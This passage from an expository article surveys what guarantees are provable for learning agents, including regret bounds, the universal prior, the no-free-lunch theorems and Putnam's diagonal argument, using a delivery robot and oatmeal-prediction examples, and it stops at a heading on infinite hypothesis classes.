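# What performance and safety guarantees are possible for learning agents

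## What a guarantee for a learning agent says

A learning agent is a machine or program that acts in an environment it does not fully know and adjusts what it does based on what happens. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and philosophy have long tried to prove guarantees about such agents in advance, for example that an agent will eventually do nearly as well as possible, or that it will almost never cause a particular kind of harm. An agent that starts out ignorant may do well in some environments and badly in others, so a guarantee must include an assumption about the environment. It must also specify what the agent is compared with. Most disagreements about what anyone can promise for a learning agent are about these two choices.

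### Actions, observations and rewards

Most of the theory uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, a number that theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and network messages, and whose observations are readings from its cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

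A delivery robot might start its first morning in an office building without a map of the building. It has a camera and can drive, turn and call the lift. It gets a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives on time and 0 for each one that does not.

The *history* h = a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂… is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* π(a | h) gives the probability of each next action a after every possible history h. An agent can learn while following a fixed policy, because the policy takes the whole history as input. For example, a robot that tries the lift, gets stuck twice and takes the ramp from then on can be following the same policy throughout. For this reason, Leike mostly treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing.

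An *environment* is a rule ν(o, r | h, a) that gives the probability of each next observation o and reward r, given the history h and the latest action a. For the robot, the environment includes the building, the people in it and whoever gives the rewards. The robot does not know which environment it is in.

The *value* of a policy in an environment is the reward that the policy will collect there on average, with later rewards counting for less:

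V(π, ν | h) = the expected value of (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …), counting rewards from the present.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Without it, the sum of rewards over an endless future could be infinite, and infinite sums can't be meaningfully compared. The factor 1 − γ at the front only keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as one now, and all rewards after the first 29 steps together have less than 5% of the total weight.

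Finally, the *prior* is the set of weights that a learner gives to possible environments before it has any data. Each environment ν that the learner considers gets a weight w(ν) > 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. Suppose the robot considers only two buildings. The lift comes promptly nine times out of ten in one and three times out of ten in the other, and each building starts with weight one half. After two prompt arrivals, Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by 0.81 and 0.09 and rescales them, which leaves 90% on the building with the better lift. An environment that starts with weight zero stays at zero whatever the robot sees.

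### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee for a learning agent has the same five parts: the class of environments it covers, the benchmark, the quantity measured, the time by which or over which it holds, and the probability that it holds. The following three guarantees for the delivery robot differ only in these parts.

| Part | Shortfall guarantee | Long-run guarantee | Staircase guarantee |
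|---|---|---|---|
| Environment class | buildings with at most 50 rooms, each reachable from every other | all buildings that some computer program could simulate | buildings where places that look alike have the same dangers |
| Benchmark | the best policy for that building | the best policy for that building | an experienced porter whom the robot can call |
| Quantity | parcels on time: at most 40 fewer than the benchmark | value: within 0.01 of the benchmark | falls down a staircase: no more than the benchmark |
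| Time | the first 1,000 trips | from some unknown date onwards | the first 10,000 trips |
| Probability | at least 95% | 100% | at least 99.9% |

The numbers are invented, but theorists have proved guarantees of each kind. The shortfall guarantee resembles "probably approximately correct" bounds. As Leike describes them, these bounds limit the number of steps on which a policy does worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

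*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines a property that closely matches the long-run guarantee, strong asymptotic ε-optimality. A policy has this property if, in every environment of the class and with probability one, the gap between the best attainable value and the policy's own value is at most ε in the limit. The staircase guarantee is modelled loosely on *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), whose agent can ask a mentor what to do and can apply what it learns to similar situations. That paper's result is about averages over chance outcomes, whereas the table gives a probability of 99.9%.

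A robot that delivers nothing for its first ten years can still satisfy the long-run guarantee, even though that guarantee holds with certainty and covers far more buildings than the shortfall guarantee. Leike makes the same complaint about limit guarantees in general, because an agent can perform badly for any finite time and still meet them.

The probability in the table covers luck inside a given building, such as whether the lift jams, and any randomness in the robot's own choices. It does not cover the choice of building, because the guarantee must hold in every building of the class. Some results are weaker and promise only a good average over the class, with each environment weighted by a prior. That average can be good even if the results are terrible in an environment with low weight.

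### Regret

The commonest way to measure a shortfall is regret. With the best policy as the benchmark, regret over m steps is

R(m) = (expected total reward of the best policy over m steps) − (expected total reward of the agent over m steps).

Rewards count in full here, with no discounting.

Suppose that a parcel sent by the ramp arrives on time with probability 0.8 and one sent by the lift with probability 0.5, whatever happened on earlier trips. The best policy always takes the ramp, and each lift trip delivers 0.3 fewer parcels on time, on average. One robot takes the ramp but rechecks the lift on every tenth trip. In 1,000 trips it makes 100 lift trips and delivers an average of 770 parcels on time, against 800 for the best policy, so its regret is 30. Over a million trips its regret is 30,000, because its average loss per trip stays at 0.03 however long it runs.

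Another robot rechecks the lift only on trips 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. That makes 10 lift trips in the first thousand and 20 in the first million, for a regret of 3 and then 6. Its total regret still grows, but so slowly that the average regret per trip goes to zero. This is called sublinear regret, and theorists call an algorithm that ensures it a "no-regret" algorithm. The name is slightly misleading, because the regret is not zero and may keep rising.

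Regret depends on both the robot and the benchmark. Plaut and colleagues measure it against the mentor, who may be far from perfect. If the mentor is the porter, who delivers 70% of parcels on time, the robot that rechecks the lift on every tenth trip has a regret of −70 over 1,000 trips, because it delivers 70 more parcels on time than the porter. It still delivers 30 fewer on time than the best policy would.

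Low regret is also different from a small gap in value. Leike's example of this carries over to the ramp and the lift. Count each trip as one step and let γ be 0.9. Whenever the robot with the doubling schedule takes the lift, its value at that moment is at least 0.03 below the best, and it never permanently stops taking the lift. So a robot that loses only about six parcels in a million trips still fails to meet the table's long-run guarantee, which has a tolerance of 0.01.

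Assumptions about the environment class appear as numbers in regret bounds. Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues for environments in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation (the state) and action, and in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Up to logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than d·S·√(A·t), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, t is the number of steps, and d measures how many steps it takes to get between states. Making a run a hundred times as long raises the bound only tenfold. But if the agent can never get back to some state, d is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret.

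### Performance and safety

Performance guarantees concern how much reward the agent collects, and they usually let good results later make up for bad ones earlier. Safety guarantees concern events that must not happen, or may happen only with a tiny probability. A regret of six parcels in a million trips is excellent, but six falls down the stairs in a million trips could mean six wrecked robots or an injured person. Plaut and colleagues call an error that nothing can repair a "catastrophe". Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

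The difference changes what counts as a good bound. For reward, Plaut and colleagues ask for sublinear regret, which means the total loss may grow as long as the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. When the only task is to avoid catastrophe, they ask that the total loss shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer. This is much stricter because a longer run has more chances for disaster.

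Neither a safety guarantee nor a performance guarantee implies the other. A robot that never leaves its charging station won't fall down any stairs, but it won't deliver anything. A high average over many robots or many runs can hide a few that ended in a trap, a situation of low value with no way out.

### Prediction and action

Some of the strongest results in the field are about learners that only predict. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) treats prediction as the task of continuing a sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. This form also covers problems that don't look like sequences. To classify a new object, for example, one can list each past object followed by its class, add the new object at the end, and predict the next entry.

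A weather forecast does not affect the weather, and once the weather is observed, the forecaster can tell how every other possible forecast would have done. The natural way to measure performance is to count the forecaster's errors, or better, the errors beyond those of a predictor that already knows the true probabilities. Even that predictor will get about half of all fair coin tosses wrong, so such errors should not count against a learner.

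When a learner acts, its choices determine which data it gets. A robot that takes the ramp learns about the ramp but not how long the lift would have taken. Leike notes that an agent can learn to predict the value of the policy it follows, but in general it does not learn the value of actions it never takes. It could be right about everything it experiences and still miss a much better option. To rule that out, it has to explore, which sacrifices reward and may be dangerous. A guarantee about prediction therefore does not imply a guarantee about action without further argument.

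### Program length and the universal prior

A learner that starts from a prior must assign a weight to each candidate environment. With ten environments and no reason to prefer any of them, it can give each a tenth. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this fails for an infinite list, because equal weights would all have to be zero. Some environments must therefore start with more weight than others, and one influential proposal is to favour the simple ones, meaning those that a short computer program can describe.

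Rathmanner and Hutter compare two strings of a thousand digits. One consists entirely of 9s, and the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely in about 25 characters. The other is random, and the only way to convey it is to write out all the digits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, or its program length for short, is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = the smallest length(p) among all programs p with U(p) = x.

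Here U is the *reference machine*, a universal computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable interpreter. For an environment ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program on U that computes ν's probabilities. No algorithm can compute K in every case, so K is a theoretical standard that practical methods can only approximate.

A string's complexity depends on the choice of reference machine. A computer could be built to print some enormous random string at a single keystroke, and on that computer the string would count as simple. Still, if an interpreter of length L lets machine 2 run all the programs of machine 1, then no string's complexity on machine 2 exceeds its complexity on machine 1 by more than L, however long the string is. This constant often makes no difference to statements about the distant future. But L can be large, and Leike notes that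 it rules out machine-independent guarantees over a finite time.

The *universal prior* turns program length into weights:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Every computable environment gets some weight, so the learner rules none out in advance. The choice of reference machine can matter a great deal, because a change that makes an environment's shortest program 100 bits longer cuts its weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives this prior as the starting point of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans for the highest expected reward over all computable environments.

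### Hume's problem of induction

We can't justify favouring simple regularities, or expecting any regularity to continue, by saying that doing so has worked well up to now. The Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why in 1739. As Henderson sets out the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, we infer from the bread that has nourished us so far that the next loaf will nourish us too, and we need a justification for the step from the observed cases to the new one. Pure logic can't provide it, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes tomorrow. Experience can't either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so defending induction by its record is circular. Rathmanner and Hutter find the same circularity in machine learning, when people assume that a hypothesis which fits many training examples will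 also fit new ones, and support the assumption by saying that it has held so far. Similarly, a thousand trips without a jammed lift logically imply nothing about the next trip. A proof that the robot will do well on that trip needs a premise about which buildings are possible or likely, and the no-free-lunch theorems make precise how little anyone can prove without one.

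## The view that nothing is guaranteed without assumptions

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned Hume's doubt about induction into theorems. They showed that if every possible world counts equally, every learning method does only as well as guessing on cases it has not yet seen. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) recounts that Schaffer called this a "conservation law for generalization performance", because whatever a method gains in some worlds, it loses in others. The results are now known as "no-free-lunch theorems". Wolpert concluded that nobody can formally justify one learning method over another without assuming something about the world.

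### A three-day example

In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, you get a bowl of oatmeal every morning, and it is either tasty (T) or not (N). Before eating it, you predict which, based only on the earlier days' bowls. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories.

A learner here is a rule that gives a prediction for every possible record. On the first morning the record is empty. On the second it is T or N, and on the third it is TT, TN, NT or NN. That makes seven records with two possible predictions each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 learners. The table below shows how many wrong predictions three of them make. "Repeat" predicts yesterday's result, "Reverse" predicts the opposite, and both predict T on the first morning.

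| History | Always T | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, so each learner is right every day on one history, wrong every day on one, and has an error rate of 1/3 on three histories and 2/3 on another three. The same is true of the other 125 learners, because for any learner, each pattern of successes and failures fits exactly one history. Take the pattern right, wrong, right as an example. The learner's first prediction doesn't depend on any data, so only one outcome on day one makes it right. That outcome determines the second prediction, and only one outcome on day two makes that prediction wrong. The first two outcomes determine the third prediction, and only one outcome on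 day three makes it right. Of the eight possible patterns, one has no failures, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

If all eight histories have probability 1/8, every learner has an expected error of 1/2, the same as a coin toss. More days don't help, because the same argument works for any number of them.

### Errors on unseen cases

Wolpert and Schaffer proved their theorems for classification, where a learner sees labelled examples and must label new ones. Suppose that bowls of oats can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are then eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. Once a learner has seen the labels of six kinds, four labellings of the other two are possible. Whatever it predicts for these two, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the fourth. Its error on the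 unseen bowls, averaged over the four labellings, is 1/2.

Wolpert measures only the *off-training-set error*, which is the error on cases outside the training data. He argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) that a score over all cases mixes up two abilities, recalling old examples and generalising to new ones. Most of learning theory uses the error over all cases, which partly explains how its positive bounds can be consistent with his theorems.

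In the full theorem the labels can be partly random, so a possible world is a probability distribution over labelled cases. With two labels and equal weight on all such worlds, every learner has an expected off-training-set error of exactly 1/2, for every training set that leaves some cases unseen. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a simpler version for k labels, where the expected error is 1 − 1/k. The main step is that, for an unseen case x and any label y,

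P(f(x) = y | training labels) = P(f(x) = y) = 1/k.

With equal weights, the labels that a learner has seen carry no information about the ones it has not seen.

Even when data show an obvious pattern, they don't favor one prediction over another without further assumptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that take whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose we learn that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would say that f(0) = 0, because f(x) = x fits the data. The remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after dividing by 19 also fits, but it gives f(0) = 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) is given by the same number of them, about 15 quintillion, so a preference for 0 over 9 must come from an assumption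 that is not in the data.

### Cross-validation and past success

The No Free Lunch theorems still apply when a scientist uses the data to choose between learners. The standard way to choose is cross-validation, which hides some of the examples, trains each candidate learner on the rest, and selects the one that best predicts the hidden examples. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines one scientist who uses cross-validation and another who selects the candidate with the worst score, a procedure he calls anti-cross-validation. The theorems cover both scientists because each one's whole procedure is a rule that leads from data to predictions, and is therefore itself a learner.

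In the oats example, suppose there are two candidate rules. One predicts the more common label in the training data for every unseen bowl, and the other predicts the less common label. If all six bowls so far were tasty, cross-validation chooses the first rule and predicts that the last two will be tasty. Anti-cross-validation chooses the second and predicts that both will be bad. Over the four possible labellings of the last two bowls, cross-validation makes 0, 1, 1 and 2 mistakes, and anti-cross-validation makes 2, 1, 1 and 0.

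Wolpert uses the same two candidates to show that anti-cross-validation can beat cross-validation. The candidates always contradict each other, so the two methods' error rates on unseen cases add up to 1. Whenever anti-cross-validation has an error rate below 1/2, cross-validation has one above 1/2, which is worse than chance.

Choosing learners by their record on earlier problems doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier problem as a single data point and apply the same count. However many problems a learner has already solved, each function that could govern the next one appears in an equal number of the remaining possibilities. They extend the point to evolution with a toy model. Each creature in a huge population is born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and survives a day only if its function returns that day's number unchanged. If the original population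 had equal shares of all functions, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 will pass a test on a new number. Selection can strengthen an existing bias towards simple functions, but this population started with no such bias.

Wolpert's more general point is that a learner's expected performance is a sum over worlds,

expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance of the learner in f).

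P(f) depends only on the world, and the other factor depends only on the learner. So any claim that a learner is good is a claim that it fits some P(f). Wolpert grants that hardly any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation. But he says nobody has written down the assumption about P(f) that would justify preferring cross-validation, even though testing theories on fresh data is central to science. His case is strongest here because almost everybody accepts cross-validation.

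### The dispute over equal weights

Wolpert summed up the theorems by saying that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". The average gives every history or labelling the same weight, and critics soon objected to that. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that equal weights amount to assuming that past examples give no information about new ones. They described the result as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that no learner does better than another in such a universe. Lattimore and Hutter make the same objection by noting that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

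Equal weights look even less neutral given that almost all the weight goes to histories with next to no pattern. Only about one in 25,000 of all 100-day histories has 70 or more tasty days. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity…*, cite a counting bound by which at most about one binary string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the philosopher Gerhard Schurz extended the argument to endless histories. Equal weights then give probability 1 to those that no computer program can generate and in which T and N each come up half the time in the long run. Schurz concluded that anyone who holds these weights as beliefs is certain in advance that induction will fail.

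Wolpert replied in 2021 that the theorems never assumed that equal weights were correct. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool, and he offers another version that averages over all possible priors instead of assuming a uniform prior over worlds. In that version too, if learner A does better than learner B under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. Wolpert adds that critics can't settle the argument just by showing that the real world isn't uniform, because a non-uniform prior might favour Reverse as easily as Repeat.

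Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that Wolpert has only moved the uniform average up a level. Take a single morning and let p be the probability that the oats are tasty. If all values of p between 0 and 1 count equally, the average probability is

∫₀¹ p dp = 1/2,

which is the equal weighting that Wolpert was supposed to have given up. The same happens over three days. If one averages all possible priors over the eight histories with equal weight, each history ends up with probability 1/8, and every learner is back at an error of 1/2. Wolpert's own derivation contains this step, since he argues by symmetry that every world gets the same average weight.

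Possibilities can also be treated equally in more than one way. Suppose instead that the oats have the same unknown chance p of being tasty every day, and that all values of p are equally likely. Then TTT and NNN each have probability 1/4, and each of the other six histories has probability 1/12. After two tasty mornings, the third will be tasty with probability 3/4. Repeat now has an expected error of about 39%, and Reverse about 61%. Whether the learners have the same expected error therefore depends on whether one treats whole histories or values of p as equally likely.

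Wolpert accused Schurz of favouring this second kind of equality and objected that statistical physics successfully relies on equal weights for whole patterns. Schurz denies favouring any particular prior. He also argues that physicists' distributions describe physical systems and do not determine what someone should believe before seeing any evidence.

How errors are scored also matters. Schurz notes that Wolpert's version treats forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 as equally bad when the outcome is 1, which makes little sense for probability forecasts. With squared error, a forecaster who says 50% every morning scores 0.25 on every history, while one who always says 100% tasty averages 0.5. So some forecasters can be better than others even under equal weights.

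Schurz has the stronger argument, because neither version of the average supports the claim that all learners are equivalent unless someone can defend the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and ask why there should be a probability distribution over worlds at all. Wolpert has to explain why anyone should hold these weights if they are degrees of belief, or what process produces worlds with those chances if they are physical.

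Part of Wolpert's case still holds. Critics who reply that our world is obviously regular are relying on past experience, and Hume questioned that reliance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point to Wolpert's more modest 1992 statement that pure reasoning cannot rule out a patternless universe. That statement doesn't depend on equal weights, and it is enough to block any assumption-free proof of good performance.

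### What holds without any average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest replacing "all learners are equivalent" with the weaker claim that for every learner there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This claim does not depend on averaging over histories. In the oatmeal table, for example, Repeat gets all three days wrong on NTN, while a learner that starts with N and then reverses gets all three right.

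The best-known theorem of this kind comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook. Take any learner that sorts cases into two classes, and let it train on m random examples, where m is less than half the number of possible cases. Then there is a distribution of labelled cases such that

- some labelling rule makes no errors at all on it, and
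- with probability at least 1/7, the learner's own rule has an error of at least 1/8.

The error here covers all cases, including those in the training data, so the result doesn't depend on Wolpert's way of scoring.

The proof starts with a set of 2m equally likely cases and considers every possible way to label them. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the cases unseen. For any unseen case, the labellings form pairs that differ only on that case. The learner gets the same data under both labellings of a pair, so it makes the same prediction, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, its error is therefore 1/2 on the unseen cases and at least 1/4 overall. So under at least one labelling, the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. Under that labelling, the error must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise the expected error would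 be below 1/7 + (6/7)(1/8) = 1/4. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives the theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can check.

This proof also averages over all labellings with equal weight, but only to show that a bad labelling exists. It does not assume that the labellings are equally likely, so the objection to Wolpert's average does not apply.

The number of possible cases grows very fast with the number of features. Objects with 30 yes-or-no features come in more than a billion kinds, so the theorem still applies after 500 million training examples. The error can also be much larger than 1/8. If there are at least k times as many possible cases as examples, the worst expected error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With ten million examples of objects with 30 features, this bound is above 49%.

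The theorem doesn't show that anyone could have known which learner to use, because the learner that succeeds where another fails may be one that ignores the data and always gives the labelling that happens to be right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also note that the claim can be false for a narrow enough problem. If the only possible histories were TTT and NNN, a learner that predicts T first and then repeats the previous outcome would make at most one mistake, and no learner could guarantee fewer.

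### Putnam's diagonal argument

The labelling that defeats a learner in this theorem may have no pattern, and few people would blame a learner for failing to predict noise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that every computable learner also fails on some perfectly regular sequence. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to give a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

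Putnam proved that no learning machine can meet both of his requirements for universality, as Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. The first is that the machine eventually detects any pattern that a computer program can produce, so that its probability for the correct next symbol rises above one half and stays there. The second is that the machine is computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

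The proof takes any computable learner and builds a sequence of 0s and 1s that defeats it:

1. Compute the learner's probability that the next bit will be 1.
2. If the probability is above 1/2, write down 0. Otherwise write down 1.
3. Show the learner the new bit and go back to step 1.

For example, suppose a learner estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2), and each bit is then chosen to be the one the learner considers less likely, or 1 if there is a tie. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. It then returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, and rises to 3/5, so the fourth is 0. The resulting sequence, 101010…, follows a simple alternating pattern, yet the learner never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

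The same procedure would defeat a cleverer learner that noticed the alternation, by producing a different sequence. The sequence is always computable, because a program can produce it by running the learner and applying the rule in step 2. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also describes the failure in terms of regret. A predictor's loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the actual bit. The learner loses at least one point at every step, whereas a predictor that uses the sequence's own program loses none. After n steps the learner's regret is at least n, so it is not sublinear.

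Carnap replied that some patterns aren't worth detecting. He said that no physicist would take seriously a law like one of Putnam's examples, under which the prime-numbered positions are red. The sequence in the proof can arise without any odd law of nature, though it looks even more artificial because it is tailored to one learner. Someone who plays a guessing game against a program and has a copy of its code can produce such a sequence by carrying out the three steps during the game.

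Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument. They propose theories over time and accept the first one that fits all the data so far, so they will eventually settle on the true theory if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this only describes a type of method. Once someone specifies which theories get proposed and when, the resulting method can't meet both of Putnam's conditions either. The remaining option is to give up computability, as with the universal prior.

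### Better learners, but no best one

The philosopher Gordon Belot collected and extended results of this kind in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020). In his setting, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and tries to predict the next bit. It *learns* the sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right.

Belot calls one type of result "better-but-no-best". For any learner, there is another that learns everything the first one does and more. The construction starts with a sequence that the old learner fails on. The new learner predicts as the old one would until it makes a mistake, then predicts the bits of the extra sequence until it makes another, and continues to alternate between the two. On any sequence that the old learner can learn, the old learner eventually stops making mistakes, so the new learner switches only finitely often. The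 same reasoning shows that it learns the extra sequence too. The construction also works for a list of extra sequences, and the new learner is computable if the old learner and the list are.

In an "evil-twin" result, a learner that predicts sequences of 0s and 1s has a twin that always predicts the opposite. If the learner is eventually always right about a sequence, the twin is eventually always wrong about it, so they never learn the same sequence.

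Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the better-but-no-best results contradict the idea that all learners are equivalent. One learner can be strictly better than another, succeeding wherever the other does and in additional cases. One can keep improving a learner in this way, but no learner is the best.

Belot also argues that each learner learns only countably many sequences, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many, which is a larger infinity. A learner that is always right from some point on has in effect guessed the entire rest of the sequence from a finite beginning, and there are only countably many finite beginnings.

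Belot then weakens the criterion for success, allowing infinitely many mistakes as long as their share of all predictions goes to zero. Each learner now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in another sense. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of bits of any finite length. One wants the learner to succeed and the other wants it to fail. The player who wants it to fail can always win by adding enough wrongly predicted bits at every turn to bring the share of mistakes back up to one half. Mathematicians call a set *meagre* if one player can always keep the sequence out of it in this way.

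This comparison has some of the weakness of Wolpert's average, because most of the sequences counted as failures have no pattern. Belot answers this objection by also considering the case where all learners and sequences are computable, so that some program could predict each sequence perfectly. Successes and failures are then both countable, but successes are still rare in a computable version of the same sense.

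### Are the theorems relevant to AI?

Some writers on AI call the theorems irrelevant because an AI system only has to work in our universe, not in every conceivable one. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning, arguing that it doesn't matter if a learner fails at problems nobody wants to solve. Rathmanner and Hutter object that the theorems make general intelligence look futile, which contradicts our experience. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), however, uses the theorems to argue that "general learning" has no meaning without a specified distribution of tasks.

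The critics are right that the theorems set no useful limit on what AI can do in this world. The theorems also apply to human scientists, who still worked out the laws of motion and the structure of DNA. A machine could do far better than any human scientist without contradicting Wolpert's or Putnam's theorems.

But "it only has to work in our universe" is itself an assumption about the environment, and it is too vague to prove a guarantee from. By Putnam's argument, even assuming a computable environment isn't enough if the learner must also be computable and match the best predictor for every such environment. A long record of success can't provide a guarantee either, for the reason Ebtekar and colleagues give.

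The theorems also apply only to rules that make predictions from data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning methods also need a set of hypotheses, which the user chooses for the problem. One can evaluate how well such a method does relative to the hypotheses it was given.

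## The view that guarantees are relative to stated hypotheses

Most standard learning algorithms take as input both data and a set of hypotheses, called a *hypothesis class*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think it makes little sense to ask what the world must be like for such an algorithm to work in general. One can still ask how close the algorithm comes to the best hypothesis in whatever class it receives, and learning theory has good answers to that.

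Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the idea from philosophers who hold a "local" view of induction. Hume supposed that all induction rests on one assumption, the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that, although each inductive inference needs some assumption, different inferences can need different ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that each local assumption still needs support, so they don't claim to have answered Hume.

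### A finite class that contains the truth

Suppose the delivery robot must learn which patches of floor are safe to drive on. It describes each patch by 30 yes-or-no features, and a person labels m random patches as safe or unsafe. The user gives the robot a finite class H of rules, one of which is always right. The robot picks any rule in H that makes no errors on the m examples. Its chance of picking a poor rule is easy to bound:

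1. Call a rule bad if it mislabels a random new patch with probability above ε. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad rule gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. This is at most δ whenever

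m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the robot's rule has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2²⁰ rules (about a million), an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.99, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 370 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only 14 more.

The formula gives a useful number only because H is restricted to a million rules. Thirty features distinguish more than a billion kinds of patch, which can be labelled in 2^(2³⁰) ways. If H contained every labelling, the formula would require about 15 billion examples, 14 times the number of kinds, and learning would have no advantage over memorising the label of each kind.

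### When no rule is exactly right

Usually the labels are noisy or the right rule is missing from the class. The standard method is then *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. For its error to be within ε of the best rule's, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

m ≥ 2(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

In the same case, this requires about 15,300 examples instead of 370. A single mistake eliminates a rule that is supposed to be perfect, but telling an error rate of 20% from one of 25% takes many examples, because chance fluctuations shrink only in proportion to 1/√m.

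The chosen rule's error has two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best rule in the class, and the *estimation error* is how much the chosen rule's error exceeds that. The bound limits only the estimation error. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, points out that the same mathematics gives a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee that, with high probability, every rule's training error is close to its true error. So if every rule in the class is poor, the user will probably see high training errors and can try another class.

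### Cross-validation and its opposite

The items in the class can also be whole learning methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a simple form of cross-validation that trains K methods on the first half of n examples and compares them on the second half. Its expected error is at most

(expected error of the best of the K) + √(ln K / n).

With 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.02 for a hundred methods and 0.04 for a million. The same calculation shows that anti-cross-validation comes equally close to the *worst* method on the list. This is a reason to prefer cross-validation for any list and any fixed distribution of examples.

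A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best method on the list doesn't contradict Wolpert's result. Under almost all labellings of a billion kinds of patch, every method on the list is wrong about half the time, so a learner that nearly matches the best one is also wrong about half the time.

Cross-validation clearly wins in some worlds, so Wolpert's result that it ties with anti-cross-validation on average still needs an explanation. In the example of the eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, suppose a learner compares any fixed rule with its exact opposite on six of the kinds, chooses whichever was right more often, and tosses a coin if they tie. Averaged over all choices of the six kinds, the learner does better than guessing on the other two under 74 of the 256 labellings and worse under 182. It does worse when the rule is right about roughly half of the kinds. For example, if the rule is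 right about exactly four kinds, and all four are among the six already seen, the learner chooses the rule and is wrong about both of the others. With a billion kinds and 10,000 examples, this effect raises cross-validation's error rate by less than one in a million, while its gains in favourable worlds remain large. Anti-cross-validation may win in more worlds, but by negligible margins.

### Infinite classes

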